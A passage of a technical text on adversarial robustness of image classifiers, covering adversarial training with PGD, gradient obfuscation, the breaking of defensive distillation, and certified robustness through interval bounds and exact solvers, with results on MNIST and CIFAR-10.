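Goodfellow and colleagues used one step per image because 40 would have taken too much computation. They trained a maxout network on the average of two losses, one for the original image and one for the same image after a sign step of ε = 0.25. This cut the error rate under a sign step of that size from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. They had also enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. The larger network's error rate on unaltered digits fell too, from 1.14 percent to an average of 0.78 percent.

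The improvement came from training on fitted noise. Training on random noise instead left the error rate at 86.2 percent when each pixel moved by exactly 0.25, and at 90.4 percent when the changes were spread evenly between −0.25 and 0.25.

The figure of 17.9 percent comes from the same one-step attack that the network had trained on, and a network can pass that test without being robust. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on sign steps using CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 grey levels. It correctly classified 87.4 percent of unaltered photographs and 90.9 percent of those altered by a sign step, but none of those altered by seven-step PGD. Sign-step noise can make photographs easier to classify because it depends on the true label, and the network can learn to infer the label from the noise. Researchers call this label leaking. Mądry and colleagues also found that sign-step training at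 large budgets gave no protection against PGD on MNIST.

Preventing label leaking does not solve the problem. The MNIST experiments in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* computed the training noise from the network's predicted label instead of the true one, and the resulting networks still had misleading gradients. Training against a one-step attack rewards a low loss equally whether the network has become robust or its loss has become so sharply curved near each training image that the gradient there leads to harmless noise.

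The table shows how often four of these networks misread test digits at ε = 0.3 after training on sign steps of that size. The last column gives their error rate under the most damaging sign-step noise made for an undefended network.

| Network | Sign step | Small random step, then sign step | Noise from an undefended network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 5 × 5 filters | 2.2% | 14.8% | 10.7% |
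| Convolutional, 8 × 8 filters in first layer | 4.3% | 40.6% | 17.9% |
| Convolutional, 3 × 3 filters | 3.7% | 17.1% | 29.3% |
| Fully connected | 25.5% | 47.5% | 32.1% |

A small random step moves the image out of the region where the gradient is misleading, and the attack then works much better within the same bound. Noise made for a different network also causes more errors than a sign step computed from the network's own gradient, even though an attacker who knows the weights should have the advantage.

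One remedy is to take some of the training noise from other networks with fixed weights, so that the network being trained cannot weaken it. Using three fixed networks lowered the 3 × 3 filter network's worst error rate under 12 transferred attacks from 29.3 to 14.5 percent at ε = 0.3. This helps against attackers who do not know the trained network's weights, but Mądry and colleagues point out that PGD still reliably fools networks trained this way when the attacker knows their weights.

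### Training with PGD at a budget of 0.3

Mądry and colleagues used PGD to make the training noise. Their MNIST network has two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters, and a hidden layer of 1,024 units. After ordinary training, a single sign step at ε = 0.3 cut its accuracy from 99.2 to 6.4 percent. The next table shows its accuracy after PGD training, with every attack limited to the same ε.

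| Attack at ε = 0.3 | Steps | Random starts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.8% |
| Sign step | 1 | – | 95.6% |
| Untargeted PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| Targeted attack | 40 | 1 | 92.7% |
| Untargeted PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| Untargeted PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

The protection lowered accuracy on unaltered digits by 0.4 percentage points. Under the targeted attack, the network mislabeled 7.3 percent of the digits, so the attacker got the chosen label for at most that share. The strongest attack tested reduced accuracy to 89.3 percent, but a stronger one could reduce it further, since more steps and more starts kept finding new errors. Noise made for other networks never brought accuracy below 95.4 percent.

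Network size matters more in adversarial training than in ordinary training. To read a digit correctly under every allowed change, the network has to keep the whole box of images around that digit on the right side of the decision boundary, which may require a more complicated boundary. Mądry and colleagues started with a network that had convolutional layers of 2 and 4 filters and a hidden layer of 64 units, then kept doubling its size. The smallest networks learned to read unaltered digits, but when trained against PGD at ε = 0.3 they gave every image the same label. Larger networks had a lower loss on altered training images.

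### What did the network learn?

The MNIST network is small enough to inspect, and Mądry and colleagues compared an ordinary version with two PGD-trained ones that started from different random weights. In the first layer, both PGD-trained networks used only 3 of the 32 filters, and each of those filters had a single nonzero weight. Such a filter processes each pixel separately rather than detecting strokes or edges. It scales the pixel, subtracts a constant and replaces negative results with zero, so its output is zero for every pixel below some threshold. Noise doesn't change the output for a pixel that stays below that threshold.

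Two filters of this kind can remove the noise from both blank and inked pixels. With invented thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7, the next layer could compute

s(x) = [max(x − 0.3, 0) − max(x − 0.7, 0)] / 0.4

This function is 0 for every pixel up to 0.3 and 1 for every pixel from 0.7 upwards.

| Original pixel | Worst value at ε = 0.3 | s | Worst value at ε = 0.4 | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (blank) | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
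| 1 (full ink) | 0.7 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.75 |

At ε = 0.3, the noise changes the values passed to the rest of the network only where the original pixel was grey. Mądry and colleagues' network could combine its filters in this way because it makes three thresholded copies of the image, but they do not report that it does.

The trained networks also differed from the ordinary one in their last layer, which adds a constant to each digit's score. These constants varied much more between digits than in the ordinary network, and the pattern was similar in both trained networks. Mądry and colleagues suggest that some labels are easy for an attacker to produce, and that the networks learned to give those labels less readily.

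They then tried to build these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training. PGD fooled this network on every test image. A single threshold might fail because it protects blank pixels but passes on noise added to the ink.

### A fixed threshold works almost as well

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* reports success with a simpler change to the input, rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 before passing the image to an ordinary convolutional network. If ε is at most 0.3, noise cannot move a pixel that starts below 0.2 or above 0.8 across the rounding threshold of 0.5. Only about 47 of the 784 pixels in an average MNIST image lie between those values, so the attacker can change few of the network's inputs. The iterative sign method at ε = 0.3 caused an error rate of at most 11.4 percent.

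Mądry and colleagues' network had an error rate of 10.7 percent under their strongest attack at the same budget. The attacks differ, and the comparison may make rounding look more effective than it is, because rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which seriously hinders attacks that follow gradients. Even so, rounding takes one line of code and seems to provide most of the resistance that the network gains from training with 40 extra gradient computations per image.

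Both defences depend on the digits looking like those in MNIST. When the researchers turned each digit by 20 degrees, both networks still read more than 95 percent of the digits correctly without noise. With the iterative sign method at ε = 0.3, the accuracy of both fell to 65 percent. Flipping five random pixels as well brought it below 50 percent. The researchers made these changes to the images before the attack and kept the same limit on the computed noise.

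### Why photographs are harder

Rounding pixels to black or white does not work for photographs, because their pixels take values across the whole range. Rounding would destroy much of the picture, and small noise could still flip the many pixels close to the midpoint. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* gives no similarly simple way to remove noise from ImageNet photographs.

Adversarial training also helps on photographs, but much less than on digits. Mądry and colleagues trained a large network on CIFAR-10 against PGD with the usual limit of 8 grey levels, about a tenth of the MNIST limit. Against 20-step PGD with the same limit, the network was 45.8 percent accurate, compared with 3.5 percent for an ordinarily trained network. On unaltered photographs, it was 87.3 percent accurate, compared with 95.2 percent for the ordinary network.

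A new defence that does well on MNIST at ε = 0.3 may therefore only be separating ink from background. To show that it does more, its designers have to test it on images where thresholding the pixels does not help.

### Noise outside the training limit

Mądry and colleagues also attacked their network with budgets other than the 0.3 used in training. Accuracy was at least as high for smaller budgets but dropped sharply for budgets just above 0.3. Thresholds would explain this, because once ε exceeds the lower threshold, hundreds of blank pixels can affect the later layers at the same time, and the network was not trained on such inputs.

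Training with a larger budget does not necessarily make a network resist larger changes. In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017) retrained the same network design at budgets from 0.1 to 1 and tested each network with the 40-step PGD attack used in its training.

| Budget in training and attack | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy under PGD |
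|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.38% | 95.53% |
| 0.2 | 99.00% | 92.65% |
| 0.3 | 98.16% | 91.14% |
| 0.4 | 11.35% | 11.35% |

At a budget of 0.4, the network apparently labels every image as a 1. The failure must come from the training procedure or the network, because another network mentioned earlier is proven to resist noise within that budget on most of the test digits.

Sharma and Chen's main experiment dropped the limit on individual pixels. Their attack lowers

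c · f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

where f is Carlini and Wagner's logit gap. The L1 term, ‖δ‖₁, favours large changes to a few pixels over small changes to many. They made the noise for three undefended networks at once, without using the weights of Mądry and colleagues' trained network, and then tried it on that network. With a confidence parameter of κ = 50, the trained network gave the randomly chosen target label to 98.5 percent of 1,000 test digits.

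The largest pixel change in these images averaged 1, the full range from blank to ink, so the attack does not refute the accuracy reported at ε = 0.3. Sharma and Chen argue instead that the maximum norm measures visible change poorly, because their altered digits looked cleaner than PGD images with a similar largest change. But the images they compared used a much lower confidence, κ = 10, at which the targeted attack succeeded on only 27.4 percent of digits and its noise had an average L1 norm of 26. At κ = 50, the average norm was 93, equivalent to turning 93 blank pixels to full ink. That is more than enough to turn many digits into others if the changed pixels are in the right places, and Sharma and Chen did not ask people to read the images at either confidence.

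Mądry and colleagues reported "quite good accuracy" under PGD with L2-bounded noise, even at a norm of 4.5, which they thought might confuse people too. But a gradient attack is a weak test of this network because pixels below all the thresholds have a gradient of zero. In *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) found that the network was still highly vulnerable to L2 noise.

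One proposed alternative is a classifier that learns to generate digits. It contains ten models, one per digit, each of which can produce many versions of its digit. To classify an image, the program searches each model for the version that best matches the image, then chooses the digit whose model gives the closest match.

A simplified version that compares only L2 distances shows why this should help. Suppose the closest 3 that the models can produce is at distance 4 from the image, and the closest 7 at distance 7. Noise of length r, in any direction, can change each distance by at most r, so the label cannot change from 3 to 7 while r is below 1.5. In practice the search may miss the closest image a model can produce, and running ten searches for every image takes far more computation than one pass through an ordinary network.

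### Results in 2026

PGD training remains the usual point of comparison, and its results on MNIST have hardly changed. In *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026) used Mądry and colleagues' network design and attacked it with 50-step PGD at ε = 0.3. The network classified 0.29 percent of the attacked digits correctly after ordinary training and 93.86 percent after PGD training. Mądry and colleagues' own 2017 network scored 93.2 percent against a 40-step attack from one start, and almost four points less against an attack with more steps and starts. The 93.86 percent would probably also fall under a stronger attack.

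Asante and colleagues were mainly trying to reduce the computation that training requires. Their method computes noise for only a fifth of the images in each batch, choosing those whose logits change most, relative to the change in pixels, when the program crops, distorts or partly erases the image. Accuracy under the same attack was 93.52 percent with this method and 91.82 percent when the fifth was chosen at random, so most of the benefit on MNIST does not require noise for every image. On CIFAR-10, under 50-step PGD with a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was 36.09 percent with noise for every image and 38.49 percent with noise for the selected fifth.

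*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) describes a way to train a network without searching for noise. While a ReLU network processes an image, the method computes a few directions in which the network is especially sensitive, and training penalizes the network's response along them. On MNIST, this took 8.7 times less computation than training with 40-step PGD. The trained network resisted L2 noise as well as one trained with 40-step PGD up to 1.2 percent of the image's norm, and as well as one trained with three-step PGD up to 2 percent. MNIST images typically have a norm of about 9, so 2 percent is roughly 0.18. That is very small compared with the average of 1.36 that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed to reach the easiest wrong label on an ordinary network.

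Another approach limits how sensitive the network can be. Suppose the layers before the last never increase the distance between two images by more than a factor of L. If the last layer keeps its label under any change to its input of length up to r, the whole network keeps its label under noise of length up to r/L. Khan and colleagues encouraged low sensitivity on MNIST by adding random noise to each training image and penalizing the network whenever its output moved too far. They combined this training with their last layer of typical digits.

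Under 40-step PGD at ε = 0.20, this classifier kept about 53 percent accuracy, while the versions without the penalty fell close to zero. It is much less robust than the network that Sharma and Chen trained with PGD at the same budget, which kept 92.65 percent, though the networks and test images differed. Its training takes less computation because it needs only one noisy copy of each image. But random noise seldom points in the direction an attacker would choose, and the trained network exceeded the intended limit for 25 percent of the sampled pairs, so training toward the limit does not guarantee that the network stays within it.

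AI agents have also worked on the training method. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave them 140 research problems, each with working code for the best human methods the researchers could reproduce. One problem was to find a better form of adversarial training under the maximum norm, tested on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each agent could take 20 actions, including three test runs. On each measure, the weakest human method scores 0 and the strongest normally scores 50.

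Across the eight problems on trustworthy machine learning, the strongest human methods averaged 45.6. The best agent, based on GPT-5.4, averaged 31.8 on its first test run and 39.4 with its final submission. The other four agents averaged between 26.2 and 33.5 with their final submissions. These averages also cover attacks, privacy and removing training data, so they do not show how well the agents did on adversarial training. Newer models have since replaced all five that the agents used.

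## How can one tell whether any noise within the budget still works?

A successful attack shows that working noise exists for that image, because anyone can check that the altered digit is within the budget and that the network mislabels it. If an attack fails, either no such noise exists or the search missed it. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of a miss. After a PGD attack with 200 steps and 10 random starts on an image of an 8 at ε = 0.1, the network still labelled the result an 8, but an exhaustive search found an image within the same budget that the network labelled 2.

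Robust accuracy measured with attacks is therefore an upper bound. If an attack succeeds on 10 of 100 images, the true robust accuracy is at most 90 percent, and a better attack may show that it is lower. A proof gives a lower bound. If a program proves that the classifier labels 80 of the images correctly under any allowed noise, the true figure is at least 80 percent. The other 10 images remain undecided because the attack failed on them and the program proved nothing about them.

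### The case of defensive distillation

Papernot and colleagues proposed a defence in 2016 called defensive distillation, which has four steps:

1. Train a network, the teacher, with a softmax that first divides every logit by a constant T, called the temperature.
2. Run the teacher on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities. A 7 might get 80 percent for 7 and 20 percent for 1.
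3. Train a second network of the same design, also at temperature T, to reproduce these probabilities.
4. Use the second network with the ordinary softmax, which has a temperature of 1.

Learning probabilities instead of hard labels was meant to reduce overfitting and so remove the blind spots that attackers exploit. In the original tests, attack success fell from 95 to 0.5 percent. On MNIST, it fell from 91 percent at T = 1 to 24 percent at T = 5 and 0.5 percent at T = 100.

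Carlini and Wagner found that the defence had mainly changed the scale of the logits. During training, the softmax divides the logits by T, so they have to be about T times larger to produce the same probabilities. At T = 100, the sizes of an image's ten logits added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary network. Step 4 removes the division but leaves the logits large.

With logits this large, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the wrong labels' probabilities to zero, and the gradient vanishes. But multiplying all the logits by the same factor does not change which one is largest, so the same noise would still change the label.

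The older attacks failed for different reasons. L-BFGS and the saliency-map attack that Papernot and colleagues used in their tests relied on the softmax probabilities, so they had no gradient to follow. A saliency-map attack on the logits avoids this problem but weights all digits equally, including those the classifier has no chance of choosing. If changing a pixel would raise the target's logit by 10 and the least likely digit's by 15, the attack does not change it. The single sign step still failed after the logits were divided by T again, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

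Their own attack, which compares logits directly, produced the chosen label for every image. For a random target on MNIST, the average noise was 0.18 in the maximum norm and 2.2 in L2, compared with 0.16 and 1.76 for an undefended network. They also trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the temperature and the size of the noise. When they repeated the saliency-map attack, its success rate did fall as the temperature rose. The original measurements were therefore sound, but they reflected a weakness in that attack and did not show that the network was more robust.

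Carlini and Wagner also broke the defence without using its gradients. They made noise for an undefended network and tried it on the distilled one. To help the noise transfer, they raised the confidence parameter κ, which made the target's logit lead by a wider margin on the undefended network. At κ = 40, the noise always transferred. Between two undefended networks, κ = 20 was enough for almost every image, so distillation made transfer harder but did not stop it.

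### Other ways to mislead a gradient attack

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and circumvented seven. They say a defence has "obfuscated gradients" when it makes gradient attacks fail even though adversarial images still exist.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three causes. Some defences include a step whose gradient is missing or wrong, such as rounding every pixel to 0 or 1. An attacker can apply the rounding when computing the label but ignore it when computing the gradient. Other defences alter the image or the network at random, so the gradient differs each time, but the attacker can average it over many runs. A third group repeatedly feeds a network's output back in as its next input. This acts like an extremely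 deep network, in which the gradient can shrink to almost nothing or become huge.

### Testing a defence with attacks

A tester should assume that the attacker knows the defence and adapts to it. Schott and colleagues did this when they tested their classifier, which compares an input with digits it generates. They attacked it under several norms, using gradients, scores alone, labels alone and noise made for other networks. They also designed a new attack based on the classifier's structure.

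The earlier results suggest that a tester should also use several random starts and at least one objective insensitive to the scale of the logits, aim at each of the nine wrong labels in turn, and count a digit as robust only if every attempt fails. If noise made for another network works better than noise computed from the defended network's own gradient, that gradient is probably misleading. If the measured robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 is above the MNIST limit of 11.35 percent, the attack is failing to find noise that works.

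AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence with fixed settings, covers several of these points and is commonly used as a minimum test. However, Scionis and colleagues point out that a high score may mean that the defence is strong or that the attack is weak, and AutoAttack can't distinguish the two. They run a large pool of attacks that search for the smallest noise that works, and for each image they keep the smallest noise that any attack finds. They use these results to plot robust accuracy against budget, and call the curve the attack frontier. They grade an attack by how much it reduces the area under the accuracy curve, as a share of the reduction achieved by the whole pool.

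Their tests, all on photographs, also show how misleading a single budget can be. When they changed the usual budget for the maximum norm, all ten ImageNet networks moved at least two places in the ranking. For noise measured in L2, their combined attacks matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 networks, using 4,000 passes through the network where AutoAttack used up to 7,566. But the frontier is built from the attacks in the pool, so it leaves out any noise that all of them miss.

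A smoothly rising loss during an attack is poor evidence about a network's robustness. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of 20-step PGD on Fashion-MNIST, using an ordinary network and networks trained on PGD noise of 0.1 or 0.2. The records covered 3,000 correctly classified images per network. The loss curves and the angles between successive gradients looked much alike in adversarially trained networks with very different robust accuracies. The number of steps before the label first changed separated these networks better, but it cannot reveal label-changing noise that PGD misses.

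Jung and Szyller look for weak points by planting test cases, called canaries, in the training data. They give a small share of the training photographs a wrong label, the one that a reference network ranks highest among the wrong classes. They select photographs for which the following score is lowest:

m(x) − ε‖∇m(x)‖₁

m is the margin between the true and the planted label, so the score is a linear estimate of the smallest margin that noise within the budget can produce. After training, they check which planted labels the network has learned, then search for noise that restores the true labels.

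In a test on CIFAR-10, canaries made up 1 percent of the training set for a network trained by Mądry and colleagues' method. Noise of up to 8/255 restored the true label for 91.10 percent of the learned canaries, whereas the ordinary attack success rate was 36.82 percent. Some of this difference is expected, because a canary still looks like its true class and the network had to learn it as an exception. The audit shows how weak the weakest points can be, but it doesn't measure how many ordinary test images a better attack would change. It is more decisive when used to test a claimed proof of robustness, because a single successful perturbation inside a certified region would refute the certificate.

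### What a proof has to show

To prove that a digit is safe, a program considers each wrong label t separately and calculates a number B_t such that

z_y(x + δ) − z_t(x + δ) ≥ B_t for every allowed δ

If B_t is positive, the true label always scores higher than t, so no allowed noise can produce t. If all nine bounds are positive, the network gives the true label to every allowed image. Someone worried only about a 3 becoming a 7 needs just the bound for 7.

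A negative bound does not prove that an attack exists, because the true smallest margin may still be positive even if the calculation is too rough to show it. The best possible B_t is that smallest margin, but finding it is NP-hard (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*), so no known method is fast for every network.

### Interval bounds by hand

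Interval bound propagation is a simple way to get a valid bound. It starts with the interval in which each pixel may lie and works out, layer by layer, an interval that is certain to contain each unit's value. Take an invented network with two pixels, two hidden units and two labels:

h₁ = max(x₁ + x₂, 0)

h₂ = max(x₁ − x₂ − 0.5, 0)

z₃ = 2h₁

z₇ = h₁ + h₂ + 0.6

For the image x₁ = 0.7, x₂ = 0.2, the hidden units are 0.9 and 0. The logits are 1.8 for 3 and 1.5 for 7, so the network outputs 3 with a margin of 0.3.

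At ε = 0.05, x₁ lies between 0.65 and 0.75 and x₂ between 0.15 and 0.25. The smallest value of h₁ is therefore 0.65 + 0.15 = 0.8, and the largest value of h₂ is 0.75 − 0.15 − 0.5 = 0.1. The table shows the rest of the calculation, and the same calculation for ε = 0.1.

| Quantity | Original | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.7 | 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| x₂ | 0.2 | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
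| h₁ | 0.9 | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.7 to 1.1 |
| h₂ | 0 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.2 |
| z₃ | 1.8 | 1.6 to 2.0 | 1.4 to 2.2 |
| z₇ | 1.5 | 1.4 to 1.7 | 1.3 to 1.9 |
| Lowest z₃ minus highest z₇ | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

Neither budget gives a positive bound, but this last subtraction wastes information. It pairs the lowest z₃, which requires a small h₁, with the highest z₇, which requires a large h₁. Gowal and colleagues avoid this by combining the last layer with the margin before they apply the intervals:

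z₃ − z₇ = 2h₁ − (h₁ + h₂ + 0.6) = h₁ − h₂ − 0.6

At ε = 0.05, the lower bound is now 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.6 = 0.1, which proves that no allowed noise turns this 3 into a 7. At ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.7 − 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.1, so the method still proves nothing.

In a larger network, a program tracks the centre c and half-width r of each interval. A layer that computes Wx + b changes the centres to Wc + b and the half-widths to |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU then replaces any negative end of an interval with zero. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice, while a thorough attack takes hundreds of gradient computations.

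### Exact solvers

At ε = 0.1, the interval method fails because it combines values that cannot occur together. For h₁ to reach its lowest value, x₁ must be 0.6, but for h₂ to reach its highest, x₁ must be 0.8. An exact method keeps track of the pixels and considers two cases:

- If h₂ is zero, the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.6, which is at least 0.6 + 0.1 − 0.6 = 0.1.
- If h₂ is positive, the margin is 2x₂ − 0.1, which is also at least 0.1.

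The margin is therefore never below 0.1, so the 3 is safe. Unit h₁ needs no second case because its input is always positive.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, turned this reasoning into a problem for a standard solver. For a ReLU whose input s lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, they introduce a switch a that must be 0 or 1. The output h then has to satisfy

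h ≥ 0, h ≥ s, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ s − l(1 − a)

These conditions force h to be 0 when a = 0 and to equal s when a = 1. The solver searches for settings of the switches and pixels that give a wrong label the highest score. If it proves that none exist, no noise within the budget can make the classifier mislabel the image.

With k undecided units there can be up to 2ᵏ cases. The solver saves time by letting each switch a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a much easier linear program with a looser bound. If that bound is positive, the solver can skip all the cases it covers. If not, it fixes one of the switches and tries again. This strategy is called branch and bound.

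For the two-pixel network, every method gives a bound that falls in proportion to ε.

| Method | Lower bound on the margin | Proves the 3 safe for ε below |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals for each logit | 0.3 − 8ε | 0.0375 |
| Intervals after combining the last layer | 0.3 − 4ε | 0.075 |
| Linear program | 0.3 − 3ε | 0.1 |
| Exact | 0.3 − 2ε | 0.15 |

At ε = 0.15, lowering both pixels by the full amount makes the logits equal, so no method could certify a larger noise budget than the exact one. The looser bounds also fall short on real digits. Tjeng and colleagues compared several fast methods with exact results for small, ordinarily trained MNIST networks. The largest noise size that any of the fast methods certified was on average less than half the smallest noise that produced the target label.

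### How much noise does PGD miss?

An exact solver can also check an attack. Tjeng and colleagues ran their solver on four MNIST networks of the same design, each trained for a different noise budget using a method that makes proofs easier. The solver reached a definite answer for every test image.

| ε | Errors without noise | Errors under PGD | Exact error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% |
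| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% |

Among the digits that each network read correctly without noise, PGD missed 11 percent of the vulnerable images at ε = 0.1 and 43 percent at ε = 0.4. It was most likely to miss an image when the smallest successful noise was close to the budget. PGD can succeed only from starting points that lead to an adversarial image, and there are probably few such points when the adversarial images barely fit within the budget. Tjeng and colleagues warn that training could therefore push each image's smallest successful noise to just below the budget, so that the network only appears robust when tested with PGD.

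The time an exact proof takes depends more on how the network was trained than on its size. At ε = 0.1, a network trained to be provably robust had 4,804 ReLUs, but only about 121 per image could switch between zero and positive, and the solver took an average of 3.5 seconds per image. In a network of the same design trained on PGD noise, about 546 could switch, and the average was 136 seconds even though the solver stopped after 20 minutes on the hardest images. On this second network, PGD caused errors on 4.10 percent of images. The solver found errors on 4.21 percent, ruled them out on 92.79 percent, and left 3 percent undecided.

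### Training a network so that proofs succeed

Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst noise an attack finds, but other noise within the budget may cause a higher loss. Certified training lowers an upper bound on the loss from any noise within the budget. Gowal and colleagues compute an interval for each logit, then calculate the bound by setting the true label's logit to the bottom of its interval and the others to the top of theirs. During training, they gradually raise the noise budget ε from 0 while shifting part of the weight from the ordinary loss to this worst-case loss.

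Training with intervals adapts the network to the method, so the loose bounds become tight. At ε = 0.3 on MNIST, intervals alone bounded the error rate at 8.21 percent, and an exact solver lowered this bound only to 8.05 percent. With a small network, one pass through the training images took 3.5 seconds with interval training, compared with 8.5 seconds for adversarial training with seven PGD steps and 1.5 seconds for ordinary training.

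Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) report in *CTBENCH* that training with tighter bounds often produces worse networks than training with looser ones. Researchers attribute this to loss functions that are less smooth and harder to minimize. Newer methods combine intervals with attacks. SABR finds a damaging image with PGD and applies intervals only to a small box around it. TAPS uses intervals for the first part of the network and PGD for the rest, so that the overestimate from the intervals partly cancels the underestimate from PGD. The resulting training losses are not true upper bounds, but the proofs still hold because a separate verifier checks the finished network over the full budget.

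Melis and colleagues combine interval training with a form of distillation. Their student network learns to give each altered image the probabilities that a PGD-trained teacher gives the original. A second term in the loss keeps the interval bounds tight. The evidence for defensive distillation was that attacks failed. Here a verifier checks the result, so enlarged logits could not produce a false certificate.

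### Certified accuracy on MNIST

The table compares accuracy under attack with certified accuracy for the same networks. The last row for each budget comes from Melis and colleagues, and the others come from Mao and colleagues. All the networks use the same seven-layer convolutional design.

| ε | Training | Without noise | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | PGD | 99.47% | 98.97% | about 0 |
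| 0.1 | Intervals | 98.87% | 98.27% | 98.26% |
| 0.1 | TAPS | 99.16% | 98.58% | 98.52% |
| 0.1 | Intervals and distillation | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% |
| 0.3 | PGD | 99.43% | 93.83% | about 0 |
| 0.3 | Intervals | 98.54% | 94.30% | 93.80% |
| 0.3 | TAPS | 98.56% | 94.66% | 93.95% |
| 0.3 | Intervals and distillation | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |

The figure for PGD training is about zero because the verifier, given 1,000 seconds per image, could not finish a proof for any of the first ten, and the researchers stopped there. It does not show that noise exists for nearly every digit. The true robust accuracy of these networks could lie almost anywhere below the attack figure. Tjeng and colleagues' results for a smaller PGD-trained network suggest that it may be fairly close to the attack figure, at least at ε = 0.1.

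For the networks trained for certification, the two measurements nearly agree. The student's true robust accuracy is between 98.53 and 98.55 percent at ε = 0.1, which leaves about two images in 10,000 undecided. At ε = 0.3, it is between 93.98 and 94.64 percent, which leaves about 66 undecided. No attack at ε = 0.3 could therefore produce a chosen wrong label for more than 6.02 percent of the test digits.

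A small change to a network can close much of the gap without making the network more robust. Tjeng and colleagues took a network with many tiny weights and zeroed the smallest 80 percent in the first layer and 25 percent in the second. The error rate on unaltered digits barely changed, from 4.18 to 4.22 percent, and the solver found noise that worked for slightly more images. Yet certified accuracy at ε = 0.1 rose from 69.19 to 81.74 percent, because the solver ran out of time on fewer images.

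On MNIST, a network can be easy to certify without losing much accuracy. At ε = 0.3, the student's accuracy on unaltered digits was only 0.58 percentage points lower than that of its PGD-trained teacher, and its accuracy under attack was slightly higher. The loss was larger on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, where the student's accuracy on unaltered photographs fell almost 20 points to 53.69 percent. Its certified accuracy there was 35.84 percent.

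The differences between certified training methods on MNIST are small. Mao and colleagues tuned six methods in the same way, and all six reached certified accuracies between 93.64 and 93.95 percent at ε = 0.3. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) argue that comparing methods at a single setting is misleading, because each can trade accuracy on unaltered images for certified accuracy. When they compared the best trade-offs each method could reach, recent advances looked much smaller than reported, especially at large budgets.

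At ε = 0.3, the certified accuracies also exceed about 74 percent, the estimated limit for a classifier that always agrees with people. The 98.53 percent certified at ε = 0.1 is therefore easier to interpret as protection against real mistakes.
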